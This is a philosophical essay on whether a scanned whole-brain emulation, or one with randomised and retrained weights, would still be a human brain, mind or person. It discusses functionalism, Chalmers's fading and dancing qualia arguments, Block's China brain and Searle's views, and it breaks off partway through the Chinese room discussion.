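# Would a digitised human brain still be a human brain, and would it remain one if its weights were randomised and retrained?

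## The two cases and the four questions they raise

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, made from a scan and detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Philosophers find the idea useful because it lets them consider separately things that have so far always come together: living tissue, the activity in it, a conscious mind, and a particular person with a past.

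Two thought experiments build on it. In one, a machine scans an adult's whole brain, and a computer runs the resulting model, *the scanned copy*, at the speed of the original. In the other, an engineer replaces the connection strengths in the same digital brain with random numbers, then trains it until it can do things again. The result is *the retrained network*. Is either of them still a human brain? The scanned copy has lost the tissue but kept what the person learned. The retrained network has lost that learning too, and keeps only as much of the brain's plan as survives the procedure.

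There is a large literature on the scanned copy, mostly under the name of mind uploading. The pairing of that case with the randomised and retrained copy has no established name. LessWrong, a forum that has discussed uploading for more than fifteen years, lists over a hundred posts on its *Whole Brain Emulation* index page, and none of their titles compares the two cases.

### Neurons, synapses and weights

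The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells it uses for signalling. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when they add up to enough, it fires, sending a short electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre to other neurons. The junction where one neuron acts on another is called a synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 forum post that estimates what emulating a brain would take, puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion, which is best read as an order of magnitude.

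Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron. This strength is called the synaptic weight, and in a computer model it is a number. Suppose a model neuron has two excitatory inputs with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and an inhibitory input with a weight of −0.6, and that it fires when the weights of its active inputs sum to more than 0.8. When only the two excitatory inputs are active, the sum is 0.9 and the neuron fires. When all three are active, the sum is 0.3 and it does not fire. This all-or-nothing picture dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts this history and contrasts the picture with the great diversity of real brain cells.

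Experience changes the weights. Some changes last seconds at most, while slower processes strengthen or weaken a synapse over minutes to hours. The brain also grows new synapses and prunes old ones over days to weeks.

The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses. The architecture is whatever stays fixed when an engineer randomises the weights: the types of cell, which neurons connect to which, and the rules by which neurons fire and synapses change with learning. Architecture and weights are clearly separate in an artificial neural network, where a programmer writes the architecture and training sets the weights, but not in a brain, where experience alters the connections as well as their strengths.

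### Making and running the scanned copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model. Later work has kept the roadmap's definitions.

Present scanning methods require the brain to be dead. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such images show the shape of the wiring well but reveal little about which signalling molecules a neuron uses or which receptors sit at a synapse, and the strength of the synapse depends on both. The thought experiment assumes a scan that records all of this accurately.

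*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a scan would have to record roughly 100 bits for each synapse, covering what it connects, its weight, its type and its position, and another 1,000 bits for each neuron. The total is about two petabytes, of which the neuron entries make up around 0.5%. Nearly everything particular to the person would then be in the synapses. But the 100 bits cover both the connection and its strength, which the retraining case is meant to separate.

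A scan alone does nothing. It is a very long list, and it needs rules that turn the state of the brain at one moment into its state at the next. Sandberg and Bostrom put this compactly. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the brain at time *t*, meaning the condition of all its neurons and synapses, and let *I* be the input from the senses. Then

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)),

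where *f* is the brain's internal dynamics and *O* its output, such as speech and movement. Running the model means computing *f* over and over in very small steps of time. At each step the computer works out, for every digital neuron, what its inputs and weights make it do next, and passes the result along. In real time, one second of this takes one second on the clock.

The same notation distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A model *simulates* a brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if its internal dynamics are the same *f* too, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

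Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may closely match the writer's style and opinions. But it will most likely make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would draw on the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

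"The same dynamics" always means the same at some level of detail, and nobody knows which level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale, the fine detail no longer matters to the brain's larger workings, much as one can reproduce what a computer does without modelling the currents in its chips. They accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants placed the scale somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Jeffrey Brown, a graduate student who works on brain wiring at MIT, has since told the McGovern Institute that there is still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

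The model also needs input, so it needs a simulated or robotic body and a world for that body to be in. It has to keep learning, too. Most demonstrations so far keep the weights fixed, and a human emulation with fixed weights might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To carry on as a person, a scanned copy would have to include the brain's learning rules. The most natural version of the retraining case also depends on those rules.

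### Randomising and retraining

Random weights are common in computing. Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a large language model starts with random weights and at first predicts text no better than chance. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and every weight is shifted slightly in the direction that reduces it. After enough repetitions, the predictions become good.

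Randomising the digital brain's weights leaves every neuron in place and connected to the same partners. Cell types belong to the architecture, so a neuron that excites its targets still excites them, and only the size of the effect is random. The model neuron with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6 might end up with 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2. Its second input alone could then make it fire, which it could not do before, and its first would have almost no influence. Randomising all 170 trillion weights erases whatever depended on the old values, including knowledge of the owner's name and the ability to recognise a face. Retraining exposes the network to a stream of input while a learning rule changes the weights, until the network handles that input well enough. Nothing in the procedure steers any single weight back to its former value.

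### Four questions in one

Asking whether something is "still a human brain" raises at least four questions. The first is whether the original thing has persisted, the second is whether it is human, and the third is whether it is the organ we call a brain. The fourth is about the mind, which is what many people who ask really want to know about.

*Is it a brain of the human kind?* One of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for emulation comes close to this question. It calls for a "species generic" emulation, which produces the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of humans. Someone could accept that an emulation meets this criterion and still insist that a brain is an organ made of cells, so the dispute is partly about what the word "brain" means. Answering this question does not settle the others. A patient under deep general anaesthesia, for example, clearly has a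 human brain but, as far as anyone can tell, no experience.

*Is it conscious?* Does it have experiences, or does it only process signals? Most people believe that dogs are conscious, though a dog has neither a human brain nor a human-like mind. People disagree deeply about the digital cases. *Duplicating the Brain* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that replacing neurons one by one with computer chips would leave a person's experience unchanged, and Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection that a perfect stand-in for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it.

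*Is it the same person?* Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful by this criterion if it is numerically the same person as the original, or a surviving continuer of that person, so that the original would have reason to care about its future as their own. They write that an exact material copy of a brain appears to meet all of their criteria, with the possible exception of this one. If the original is still alive, the copy may be human and conscious, but there are now two people.

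*Is it a human-like mind?* This question concerns how the thing thinks, feels and wants, regardless of what it is made of or who it is. The nearest criterion in the roadmap is "social role-fit", the ability to fill some human role, such as a job, and be accepted in it. An alien raised from birth by a human family might joke, sulk and hold grudges as the rest of the family does. It would then have a fairly human mind but not a human brain, because it has nothing like neurons in its head.

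Researchers in the field already keep these questions apart, mostly to avoid the hard ones. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene how much detail an emulation would need, and specified the social role-fit criterion to set consciousness aside. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out both consciousness and the preservation of personality. Sandberg and Bostrom also concentrate on the lower criteria, and say it is not obvious how the criteria about social roles, minds and persons relate to each other. So a person may, without contradiction, call the retrained network a human brain but deny that it is the original's, or call the scanned copy the same person but deny that it is a brain.

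### What the retraining case leaves open

The scanned copy is fairly well defined once the level of detail is fixed. The retrained network is not, because "randomise the weights and train it again" describes many possible procedures, and the resulting networks could differ from one another as much as any of them differs from the original.

The engineer must choose which synapses to randomise. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the abilities animals are born with to circuits that the genome encodes, although the genome is far too small to specify all the wiring. The strength of some synapses, such as those in the circuits that control breathing, is therefore largely inherited. Randomising every synapse would erase these inherited strengths too, and with them perhaps the hunger, pain and interest in faces that would have guided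 a child's learning. Randomising only the synapses that store learning would spare the inherited ones, but the engineer would need a way to tell the two apart, and experience may have adjusted the inherited ones too. If people also store some of what they learn in properties of the neuron itself, such as the threshold at which it fires, then randomising only synapses would leave part of the original's learning in place.

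Another choice concerns the wiring. Because the brain grows and prunes synapses throughout life, an adult's connectome is partly a record of what that adult has done and learned. An engineer who keeps the adult wiring and scrambles the strengths has erased a good deal of this record but not all of it. The alternative is to go back to something like the wiring of a newborn, which a scan of the adult does not contain. The engineer would have to borrow it from an infant's brain, or regrow it from the rules of development. (In a model the distinction is partly a matter of bookkeeping anyway, since a connection with a weight of zero does the same work as no connection.)

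Retraining also requires a learning rule. Many of the brain's own rules adjust a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and hormones, sleep and stress all affect how the rules operate. These rules are poorly understood. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would drift away from its original, much as a person on a drug for a long time remains recognisable but learns and feels differently. An engineer might prefer backpropagation, which is well understood and effective. But the learning rules are part of the brain's architecture, so retraining with backpropagation would change the architecture as well as the weights.

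The last choice is what to train on, and it has the widest range:

- A human childhood, with a simulated or robotic body, caregivers and other children. At real-time speed, reaching adulthood takes about two decades.
- The recorded life of the original. A diary is much too thin for this, as the language-model example showed. One could try recordings of the brain itself: *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes training a set of artificial networks, one for each part of a brain, until together they reproduce the data from that brain, down to its electrical signals.
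- Text, as for a language model, with no body and no one to look after it.
- Something inhuman, such as share prices or the echoes by which a bat finds its way.

Two options for the synapses, two for the wiring, two for the learning rule and four for the training material make thirty-two procedures, and each option has finer versions. If only the learned synapses are randomised, and the network has a newborn's wiring, the brain's own learning rules, a body and a family, training it is close to raising a child with roughly the same inherited traits as the person whose brain was scanned. If every synapse is randomised and the network keeps the adult wiring but is fitted to share prices by backpropagation, the result is a forecasting program with very unusual wiring. A network trained on the original person's recorded life falls somewhere between the two, and it might well claim to be that person.

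## The view that the same organisation gives the same mind

Functionalism is the view that causal role determines what kind of mental state something is, whatever material plays that role. Pain, for example, is caused by injury, makes a person wince and pull away, and leaves them wary of whatever hurt them. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role, in a system whose other states also play theirs, is pain. A rival theory identifies each type of mental state with a type of neural state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to imply that a creature with a brain unlike ours could not share our sensations or beliefs, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Functionalists regard that as a kind of chauvinism.

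On the functionalist view, if the scan and the model are accurate, the scanned copy remembers, believes and wants what the original did, because whatever did some job in the original has a counterpart doing the same job in the copy. Many people would accept this and still doubt that the copy feels anything.

David Chalmers makes the best-known argument that a digitised brain does feel something. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he concedes that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either. He sees no principled reason why only one of them could be conscious, so by default he assumes both can be. Our ignorance about both gives little reason for confidence about either, and Chalmers does not rest his case on it.

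### What has to stay the same

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance. If a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. ("Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.)

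A description of a functional organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules for how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts, and how the outputs depend on those states. This is much the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's functions *f* and *g*, with the brain's state divided among its neurons. The description leaves out what the parts are made of.

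"Fine enough" means fine enough to settle how the system is disposed to behave. Two interacting hemispheres also form a functional organisation, but it is far too coarse. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be. If other cells in the brain turn out to matter, they count as parts too. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping brain does not share the experiences of a waking one with the same organisation. Chalmers calls systems that meet these conditions functional isomorphs.

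The scanned copy is an isomorph of the brain only if a computer can compute what the brain's parts do, which Chalmers assumes. Because brains are noisy, a copy could at most match the original's probability of entering each next state, which fits the tolerance that Sandberg and Bostrom allow.

Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that one can imagine, without contradiction, an isomorph that feels nothing, just as one can imagine a world in which relativity is false, but he argues that our world contains no such isomorph. He therefore claims that the right organisation always brings experience with it, not that experience is nothing more than functional organisation.

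### Replacing Dave's neurons

If the principle is false, there could be a silicon robot with exactly the same organisation as a man called Dave, but with no conscious experience. At a basketball game, Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. The robot is in the same situation and says the same things, without experiencing any of this.

We can imagine a series of cases between Dave and Robot. A surgeon replaces one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to every combination of incoming signals just as the neuron would. Tiny devices convert the chemical and electrical signals into digital ones for the chip, and convert its output back. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and connects the two chips directly, so they need no converters between them. This goes on until no neurons are left and Dave has become a copy of Robot.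 Every system in the series has the same organisation and behaves in the same way.

Dave was conscious at the start and Robot, by assumption, is not. The experience must therefore have ended somewhere in the series, either suddenly or by fading.

If Dave's experience ended all at once, replacing a single neuron would take him from experiencing a whole basketball game to experiencing nothing. The surgeon could then turn his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because any particular point for the change would be arbitrary and no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Even in physical systems where small causes can have large effects, he argues, the effect varies continuously with the cause, so there would be intermediate cases. The surgeon could also replace the critical neuron bit by bit, until the whole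 of Dave's experience depended on a few molecules.

If it faded, then partway through there would be a man, Joe, whose experience is faint. He sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as barely a twinge. But Joe has Dave's organisation, so he raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise. If what someone believes depends on how their mind works, he also believes what he says. He reasons as well as Dave does, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

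Chalmers knows of no real case like this. People's experience fades as they fall asleep, but they also stop functioning as they do when wide awake. A dog's colour experience is less rich than a person's, but the dog is also worse at telling colours apart. Chalmers concludes that experience most plausibly stays the same throughout the series, which would mean that Robot is conscious. He does not call this a proof. An opponent can still accept that Joe is possible, but that means accepting something less plausible than they might have expected.

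Chalmers also imagines a series in which tiny people replace the neurons, then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one person does all the work. The argument needs this extension to cover the scanned copy, because a computer running a brain model similarly stores the states of the neurons in memory and works through them. Someone could accept the argument for chips wired together like neurons but reject it here. Supporters of integrated information theory reject it here because they tie consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware.

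### Switching between red and blue

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because the systems in between could have intermediate colour experiences and still make every distinction they claim to make. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility, called dancing qualia.

A series of systems runs from Dave, who sees red, to an isomorph that sees blue, with neighbours differing physically in at most a tenth of their parts. Ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue, so somewhere two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, we can assume Dave is one of the two. A surgeon builds the chip circuit that distinguishes the other system from him and installs it in Dave's head alongside the neurons that do the same job, with a switch between them.

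Dave looks at a red apple. The surgeon flips the switch and the apple looks blue to him, then flips it back and it looks red again. Dave notices nothing, because his organisation is the same with the switch in either position, so he makes the same judgements and shows no surprise. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain are changing all the time while the neurons continue to function in the same way. If the material affected experience independently of how the neurons function, the colours we experience might be switching constantly without our noticing.

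Chalmers lists some gaps in the argument. A switch that replaced half the brain might create a new person, with no earlier experience for comparison. A very slight change of shade, or a change at the unattended edge of vision, might go unnoticed, though he thinks it would be odd for nature to allow only these. The argument also leaves open the possibility that experience depends directly on a person's past, and not just on the traces it has left in their brain. A perfect isomorph with a different past might then have different experiences. This matters for the scanned copy, which remembers a childhood but came into existence recently. Chalmers considers such direct dependence on the past implausible, though the switch cannot test for it.

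In principle, someone could carry out the switching experiment. Chalmers says we already know that the subject will report no change, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the set-up guarantees that report whether or not the colours change, so it is hard to see how it could support either side. Both arguments depend on the assumption that a rational person cannot be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

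### Could Joe be wrong?

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reviews the main objections to this assumption and adds a new reply. The philosopher Ned Block holds that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes by which he judges his own experience fail completely. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because their organisation is the same. But this assumes that organisation settles such matters, which is what the two sides disagree about. Mogensen also notes that Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading one, but now prefers the fading one.

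Patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, also make a mistake like Joe's. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe is perfectly sensible. That difference is real, but it does not explain why the mistake should be impossible without the impairment. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory creates a further difficulty, because it holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even when that activity is not available for the person to report. Mogensen argues that experience and judgement could then fail to match even in healthy people.

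Mogensen's own reply keeps the assumption about introspection but denies that anything fades. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity across a living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he certainly doesn't have a fainter one. Joe is therefore not mistaking a faint experience for a vivid one, and no single replacement takes him from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious.

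However, the surgeon could begin by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. Joe would then presumably lose his sight but keep his hearing, while still insisting that he could see, so he would again be mistaken about his experience without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. This is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. Anyone who rejects it in favour of a local theory like Lamme's already has grounds for doubting the assumption about introspection.

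So someone who believes that consciousness requires a living brain can resist the argument without accepting anything as strange as Joe's mistake. But Mogensen gives no independent evidence that living tissue is required. His view also requires that in some cases it is neither true nor false that someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept.

John Searle, who argues that simulating a mind is not the same as producing one, describes gradual replacement differently. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagines a patient whose doctors put more and more silicon chips into a failing brain. The patient's mental life might continue as before, or it might continue while the patient slowly becomes paralysed. Or the patient's experience might shrink while their behaviour stays normal. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out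 that they are going blind, but hears their own voice report seeing something red. Searle thinks it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could do everything neurons do. He uses the three stories to show that consciousness and behaviour can each occur without the other.

Chalmers sets the paralysed patient aside, since a system that stops working properly is not an isomorph. He answers the story of the trapped patient by arguing that nothing in the brain could account for the panic. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when Dave was enjoying the game, and no other process in the brain has changed. A shift from red to blue might conceivably go unnoticed, but a change from pleasure to horror is a change in what the person thinks.

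This seems right about the case Chalmers describes. But Searle requires only that the chips reproduce the nervous system's overall inputs and outputs. If the processing inside were different, there could be a frightened person in there who no longer controlled their voice. Searle's story is therefore a better warning about a system that matches someone's behaviour than about one that reproduces the activity of each neuron.

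Vasilyev (2021), in *Human Mind and Its Carriers*, finds Searle's arguments unconvincing and thinks Chalmers's depend on a hidden premise that only some dubious theories of mind could support. He concludes that nobody can currently predict what gradual replacement would do to a person.

### A nation organised like a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block tried to show that functionalists count too many things as minds. He asks us to imagine an artificial body whose brain is the population of China, then about a billion people. Each person has a two-way radio and a simple rule: if the system is in a certain state and a certain signal arrives, send a certain reply and change the state. Satellites display the current state in the sky. Together the rules make up a machine table, which specifies what a mind would do next in any state and with any input. For an hour, the nation has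 the functional organisation of a human being. Block thinks there is at least serious doubt that the nation as a whole would feel pain if someone trod on the body's toe, and that functionalists need to give a reason to dismiss that doubt.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the numbers. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they calculated that it would take at least 10^30,000,000 people to represent the complexity of a mind. A table that lists states of the whole brain does become extremely large, because just a hundred million parts that can each be on or off have about that many combined states. But if each person instead did the job of a single neuron, about 86 billion people would be enough, though that is still more people than exist.

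Another reply is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like a promising place for feelings either. Block agrees, but points out that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains and experiences, whereas we don't know whether nations can. He adds that people designed the nation to mimic us, so if its body screams, we can explain the scream by the design without supposing that anything feels pain.

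Block's point about mimicry also applies to the scanned copy. An engineer built it to do what the original would do, so it will say it is conscious whether or not it is. Since that makes its reports poor evidence, a functionalist needs something like the replacement argument instead. The retrained network's reports could be better evidence if it grew up in a family and used the brain's own learning rules, because nobody would have designed its winces to match anyone else's. They would lose this advantage if it was trained on human text or recordings of the original person.

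Chalmers responds to the nation example by imagining that Dave's neurons are replaced with people one at a time. Again, Dave's experience could disappear suddenly, fade, or never change. If Joe's mistake is implausible when half his brain is chips, it should be just as implausible when half of it is people with radios.

Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had proposed that nothing can feel pain if its parts have the sort of organisation that allows a thing to feel pain. Block rejects this by imagining settlers on a distant planet who eat food whose elementary particles are minute spaceships with crews. Over several years the settlers' bodies come to consist of these ships, but they would surely still feel pain. Their neurons work as they always did, whereas nothing in the nation need work like a neuron. Block suspects that this is why people readily grant experience to the settlers and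 doubt it in the nation. The scanned copy falls between the two because it has no neurons, but for each neuron in the original brain it has a part that reproduces how that neuron works.

The implications of this view depend on how fine the organisation has to be. If a coarse description is enough, a great many things may have minds, perhaps including Block's nation. If the description must go down to the molecules inside cells, perhaps only living tissue can meet it. Mogensen, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if there are no silicon isomorphs of brains. The principle would then be of no use to anyone who hoped to survive in a computer. Some functionalists deliberately narrow the view. A blog post called *China brain* describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's proposal that mental roles belong to the specific physical mechanisms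 that carry them out. This would let a functionalist avoid calling Block's nation conscious, but it would also put the scanned copy's consciousness in doubt.

### Slow, paused and fast

The first thought experiment specifies that the computer runs the copy in real time. Functionalists mostly think that speed makes no difference to the copy's experience, because the description of a functional organisation includes how each state depends on earlier ones, but not how many seconds pass in between. Block, who argues against functionalism, also denies that speed matters. In reply to the objection that the nation in his example would be too slow to have a conversation, he says that we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow them only in time-lapse films.

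Suppose a computer runs the copy a million times slower than the original brain, so that one second of the copy's thought takes eleven and a half days. If the simulated body and surroundings slow down by the same factor, every state still follows from the one before it as it should, and the copy has no way of telling. Slowing down only the hearing would change the organisation, because signals would then reach other parts of the brain at the wrong moments.

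Pausing is similar. When the computer resumes, it calculates the next state from the last one, so the copy experiences no gap, although it may be puzzled if a clock in the outside world has jumped forward. A functionalist would most naturally say that the copy has no experience during the pause, because it does not respond to anything. Block explains that a system's organisation depends on what it *would* do in other states or with other inputs, as well as on what it actually does. A paused program would do nothing, whatever its state or input. Human experience may have similar gaps. Mogensen mentions evidence that it ordinarily comes in separate frames, with intervals between them that go unnoticed because there is no conscious subject during them.

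Chalmers admits that his switching argument does not quite cover differences in speed, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than its neighbours cannot take over from neurons. One would first have to adjust the speed of the whole system. That adjustment might itself change the experience, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

Speed does matter for living in the world. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through a room, and he is willing to call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He thinks speed matters relative to the surroundings, so the slow machine would do just as well in a world slowed by the same factor. He doesn't think that consciousness switches on at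 some critical speed.

Dennett thought it likely that only living brains could be fast enough. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. The largest supercomputers have since passed that figure, but Dennett worried that it might be far too low. If molecules inside each neuron do part of the computing, a simulated neuron might never keep up with a real one. He called this possibility speculative and reported Rodolfo Llinás's objection that such fast molecular events could not affect the neuron's much slower spikes quickly enough to be useful.

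Running too fast would also cause problems for a copy. At a thousand times normal speed, it would experience a ten-second silence in a conversation as nearly three hours. It would need a simulated world that ran at the same speed, or it would have to tolerate long waits.

### When the weights change

Randomising the weights changes the fine-grained organisation, because the weights help determine how one neuron's state depends on another's. Retraining produces new weights that function similarly in some respects but differ from the old ones. The retrained network no longer meets the condition in Chalmers's principle, so the principle does not guarantee that it has the original's experiences.

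A coarser description does little to show that the retrained network has the same organisation as the original. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine behaviour, and the retrained network behaves differently: it can't give the name of the brain's owner, for example. Even if someone trained it on recordings until it behaved exactly like the original, its parts might produce that behaviour in a different way.

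Changing the weights gradually, as the surgeon changed Dave's neurons, would not restore the guarantee, because the person's functioning would change too. They would forget names, misjudge distances and eventually stop making sense. If their experience faded or fell apart at the same time, that would be no more surprising than experience fading when someone falls asleep. The argument depends on a case like Joe's being implausible, and no such case would arise here.

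It doesn't follow that the retrained network is unconscious. The principle is that systems with the same organisation have the same experience, and it doesn't cover systems whose organisation differs. Any two people differ in fine-grained organisation, yet both are conscious.

The principle helps somewhat if one compares the network with a living counterpart, a brain of ordinary tissue with exactly the retrained network's wiring, weights and learning rules, in the corresponding state. If this brain would be conscious, then by the principle so is the network, and in the same way. If the engineer randomised only the learned weights, began with a newborn's wiring and gave the network a body and a childhood, the living counterpart would be very much like an ordinary human adult, and a functionalist should conclude that the network is conscious. It would be a different mind from the original,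 with its own memories and habits. For the network with adult wiring that backpropagation has fitted to share prices, the counterpart is human-like tissue that forecasts the market, and nobody knows whether that would feel anything. Chalmers says his principle leaves open which kinds of organisation give rise to experience and what kind of experience each one gives.

The network is even harder to assess after the randomising and before the training. Chalmers's 1995 argument starts from someone who is already conscious, and does not cover a system that has yet to learn. If the engineer randomised only the learned weights, the inherited circuits for pain and hunger might still work, and the network would be somewhat like a newborn. If the engineer randomised everything, the network might stop firing, fire uncontrollably or produce noise. A functionalist who holds that pain simply is a certain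 causal role can say that such a network has no pain, because nothing in it plays that role. This conclusion does not follow from Chalmers's more cautious version, in which organisation brings experience by a law of nature, because nobody has worked out which organisations the law covers.

Suppose, though, that the fully random network has no experience and the trained one does. Training consists of a very large number of small changes to the weights, so experience must begin somewhere among them. It could start faint and grow richer along with the network's abilities. But if there are no borderline cases of consciousness, as Chalmers is inclined to think, one small change must still take the network from no experience to some. He finds it almost incredible that changing a single neuron could suddenly end rich experience. The sudden start of faint experience is less dramatic, but it would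 still need a sharp boundary, and his principle does not indicate where in the training that boundary would fall.

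## The view that a simulated brain is not a brain

Even if functionalists are right that the scanned copy thinks and feels as the original did, it may not have a human brain, just as the alien that grew up in a human family does not. Other opponents think functionalists are wrong and that a computer running a model of a brain has no experience at all, either because it is not alive or because its circuits affect one another in the wrong way.

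### The brain as an organ

Aristotle wrote in *On the Soul* that an eye that cannot see is an eye in name only, like a painted or stone eye. By this test, a preserved brain in a museum jar is not really a brain, and neither is one that technicians have fixed and sliced for scanning. The scanned copy seems to do better, since it recognises faces and makes plans. However, Aristotle also held that a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and remarked that nobody could make a saw out of wool. Whether a computer is the wrong material for a brain depends on what a brain's function is.

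Aristotle believed that the brain cools the blood and that the heart is the seat of perception, but his word for the brain referred to the same organ as ours does. Later anatomists discovered that he was mistaken about brains. If his word had meant "whatever cools the blood", they would have discovered instead that nobody has a brain. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people apply words such as "gold" and "water" to samples of a kind, and find out afterwards what the kind is like. If "brain" is such a word, doing what a brain does is not enough to make something a brain.

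One way to define a brain is by its evolved function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that an organ's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why organs of that sort still exist. On this view, a malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart because it descends from hearts that kept animals alive by pumping. This fits medical usage better than Aristotle's test, since doctors still call a patient's brain a brain after it fails.

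The scanned copy may pass this test even though it has no parents, because Millikan's account also covers things that people copy from earlier things. A new hammer has the function of driving nails because earlier hammers drove them. An engineer who copies a brain's organisation because of what it does may pass on its function in the same way. Someone who wants to exclude the copy for certain has to add that a brain consists of living cells and grows as part of an animal, which makes the material part of the definition.

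A simulated brain can be compared to an artificial heart, which has no cells or evolutionary ancestors but can keep a patient alive by pumping blood. Whether it is a heart depends on why someone asks. A doctor who wants to know what is moving the blood may count it as one, while a pathologist listing the patient's own organs will not. The word "artificial" doesn't settle the question, because it applies to artificial light, which is light, as well as to artificial flowers, which are not flowers.

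The artificial heart pumps real blood, though, which a computer simulation of a heart does not. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) lists blood circulation, digestion and metabolism among the functions that necessarily involve a particular material. The closest equivalent of an artificial heart would be a computer connected to a living person's nerves and able to release hormones into their blood. A copy in a simulated body is more like the simulated heart. But much of a brain's work is receiving signals and sending commands, and a computer can really do that, for example by moving the arms of a robot it is connected to.

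People use "brain" to name either a function or a biological kind. Adding "human" favours the biological reading, because it names a species. In the ordinary sense, then, the scanned copy is not a human brain, though one could fairly call it an artificial brain. A functionalist can accept this without giving up much, because functionalism is a claim about minds, not organs.

### Water pipes and rainstorms

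Biological naturalism is a more serious objection to counting the copy as a brain. On this view, consciousness depends on properties of living brains that a computation does not reproduce. Searle named the view, and his most famous argument for it is about understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. People outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing everything that a computer running the same program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

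One reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument, which he credits to people at Berkeley and MIT, describes something close to the scanned copy. In it, a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Its proponents argue that if this program does not understand Chinese, then neither does the speaker.

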